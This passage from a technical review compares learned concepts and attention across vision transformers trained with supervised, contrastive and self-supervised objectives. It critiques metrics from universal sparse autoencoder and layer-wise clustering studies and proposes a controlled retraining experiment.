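Instead of extracting concepts separately and then matching them, researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the final layers of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the contrastive image-text model. Each model $i$ has its own encoder, which turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a sparse code $Z$ over 6,144 shared concepts. Each model $j$ also has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$. Training picks one model at a time to provide the code and asks all three decoders to reconstruct their own model's activations from it:

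$$L = \sum_j \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F .$$

Concept 500 therefore means the same thing in all three models, to the extent that training succeeds. The shared concepts include yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, and dogs' faces without the eyes.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the models share each concept by calculating the entropy of its activity across them. The entropy is 1 if the concept is active equally often in all three models, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts were at the top of this scale. Another group clustered around 0.6, close to the value for a concept that is active equally often in two models and never in the third ($\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$).

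A concept with high entropy doesn't necessarily respond to the same patches in all three models, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted "co-fires", cases in which a concept is active in all three models on the same input. For roughly the top 100 concepts, 50% to 80% of activations were co-fires. Over the top 1,000, co-fires made up an average of 34% of activations for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised ViT and 27% for DINOv2. The researchers take this as a sign that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2.

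The measure doesn't establish that conclusion, which would matter here because it concerns a contrastive and a supervised model. A co-fire requires a concept to be active in all three models, so each concept has the same number of co-fires in every model. The percentage is lower in DINOv2 only if the concept is active more often there than in the other two. Counting co-fires separately for each pair of models would show whether the conclusion is right.

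They also report that concepts with more co-fires contribute more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among those that co-fire often. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation that Mahner and colleagues found. However, some of the correlation results from how importance is measured. The measure includes average activation, and a concept that is active often tends to have both a larger average activation and more co-fires.

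The shared dictionary could also create some of the agreement, because its training rewards concepts that help to reconstruct all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore trained a separate dictionary for each model and looked for the shared concepts in it. Counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match, they found 38% of the shared concepts in the supervised model's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. (The cosine is valid here because both dictionaries describe the same model.) They suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. To judge this, we would need to know how much two separately trained dictionaries for the same model overlap, since these can also differ considerably.

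Some concepts were active almost exclusively in one model. In DINOv2, these included converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. In SigLIP, they included concepts active for both a thing and its written name.

### Agreement at different depths

In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) compared a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP, DINO and MAE layer by layer. They grouped each layer's patch tokens into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and measured how strongly each patch belongs to it. Two models' concepts match if they group the same pairs of patches together and separate the same pairs.

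For every pair of models, agreement was higher in the first half of the network than in the second. It was higher between DINO and MAE than between either of them and CLIP or the supervised model. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the models learn similar basic features and then specialise for their training tasks. Other studies also found similar early heads and features, but this comparison covers whole sets of clusters. Vielhaben and colleagues matched individual concepts one to one only between DINO and MAE, in layer 6, where the concepts for zebra stripes and blurriness had close counterparts.

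The lower agreement in late layers may partly come from the clustering. Two clustering runs on the same model also agreed less with depth, levelling off at around 0.84 for most models. The supervised model's clusters were particularly unreliable from about layer 8, and its representation changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10. Comparing the agreement between models with the agreement between runs at each layer would show how much of the late divergence is real. The index also isn't corrected for chance. With ordinary clusters, two unrelated divisions of the patches into 100 equal groups would agree on 98% of pairs, because both put nearly every pair in different groups. The memberships in this study are graded, so that figure doesn't apply directly, but a baseline from shuffled memberships is still necessary.

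How a representation is described can also affect how similar two models look. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained a sparse dictionary for each model and compared which images were nearest neighbours. Agreement was generally higher with sparse features than with the original vectors, and MAE's low agreement with other models largely disappeared. MAE may therefore contain many of the same features but weight them differently. The study also correlated two models' sparse features under the best possible pairing and tested whether they were independent. Rejecting independence shows little about how much the models share, because a handful of shared features would be enough.

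Kondapaneni and colleagues use a looser test than one-to-one matching. They train a regression to predict a concept in one model from all the activations of the other. This would find a concept like "striped" even if the other model spreads it over several directions. A successful prediction shows that the information is present in both models, whereas one-to-one matching tests whether both have a separate direction for it.

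### Objective or training data

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. In a plot of the models by similarity, training objective separated them more clearly than architecture or size did. Image-text models were the most similar to each other.

The study's main result concerns whether models that are more alike on one dataset are also more alike on another. It does not settle whether the objective or the data matters more, though the title could suggest that it does. Relative similarity was most consistent across datasets among self-supervised models and least consistent between image-text and supervised models. Comparing CLIP with a supervised ViT on ImageNet photographs alone may therefore be misleading, so any matching should use several kinds of images.

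The study also can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. None of its image-text models were trained on ImageNet, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised. Mahner and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of data may matter less than expected, at least for universality. Six networks trained on ImageNet-1k scored about the same as six similar ones trained on ImageNet-21k, and seven versions of CLIP trained on different web collections varied less than a random set of seven networks. But two networks can have equal universality and still share different concepts.

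### Other differences between the checkpoints

Captions are a separate confound from the amount of data. CLIP differs from a supervised ViT both in its contrastive loss and in learning from captions, which describe colours, places and actions that class labels leave out. Comparing the SimCLR and CLIP models in the SLIP family helps isolate the effect of captions, because both were trained on the same 15 million images but only CLIP's objective uses the captions.

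DINOv2's 14-pixel patches don't line up with the 16-pixel patches of other models, so the patches can't be correlated one to one. Shrinking DINOv2's input to 196 by 196 pixels gives it the same 14 by 14 grid as a ViT-B/16. Each patch then covers the same part of the photograph in both models, but DINOv2's input has a lower resolution.

Registers matter because artifact tokens can dominate a correlation. If two unrelated modes give responses of 1 or −1 on 196 ordinary patches, but both give 20 on the same four artifact patches, their correlation over all 200 patches is 0.89, almost entirely because of the artifacts. If the artifacts are on different patches in the two models, they can hide a real match. Some models are affected less than others. In an example from Nozawa and colleagues, DINOv2 without registers had only one artifact patch. *Objects as Addresses* describes a head in SigLIP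 that sends about a third of every patch's attention to one patch, and notes that SigLIP has neither a class token nor registers to absorb it. Using ranks instead of raw responses, or leaving out the artifacts, would reduce these effects.

### A controlled comparison

Adjustments like these can't remove the differences in training, so a proper test would have to train new models. One design uses four versions of ViT-B/16, all trained on the same photographs:

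| Model | Loss | Information besides the images |
|---|---|---|
| A | Classification | Class labels |
| B | Image-text contrast | Class labels written as captions |
| C | Image-text contrast | Full captions |
| D | Contrast between two views | None |

A and B receive the same information, so a difference between them would come from the loss. (Each batch for B should contain at most one image per class, or the loss would treat correct captions as wrong answers.) B and C share a loss, so a difference between them would come from the captions' content. C and D differ in whether the contrast involves text, as CLIP and MoCo v3 do.

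All four models should have the same patch size, registers, optimiser and weight decay, and should process the same number of images. Image distortions are harder to equalise because they are part of the objective in D. Giving every model the same distortions would isolate the effect of the loss, but would make the supervised model less typical.

Three seeds for each version would give 12 models, which form 12 pairs with the same objective and 54 with different objectives. The researcher would match the query-key modes in every pair, using the same patches from several datasets and allowing matches between different layers. The same-objective pairs would provide the ceilings for agreement. If A and D agree nearly as well as two A models or two D models trained with different seeds, the objective has little effect on which concepts attention relates. Retraining A and D on different photographs,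 and separately without registers, would show whether the photographs or the registers have a larger effect than the objective.

A smaller version of this test could be run now on MoCo v3 and DeiT trained without a teacher. They are the fairest pair among the public checkpoints, although their training recipes differ. Without retrained copies of each model, there would be no ceiling to compare agreement against, so poor agreement would be hard to interpret. But if many modes matched well above the shuffled floor, that would be direct evidence that supervised and contrastive attention relate some of the same things.

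Correlated responses don't prove that two modes have the same effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues test this for concepts by replacing a concept's values in one model with values predicted from the other, then checking whether the first model's classifications change. To test it for attention, a researcher could predict a mode's query and key responses in the supervised model from its partner in the contrastive model, insert them, and measure how much the attention map changes. Predictions from a retrained supervised model would be the control.
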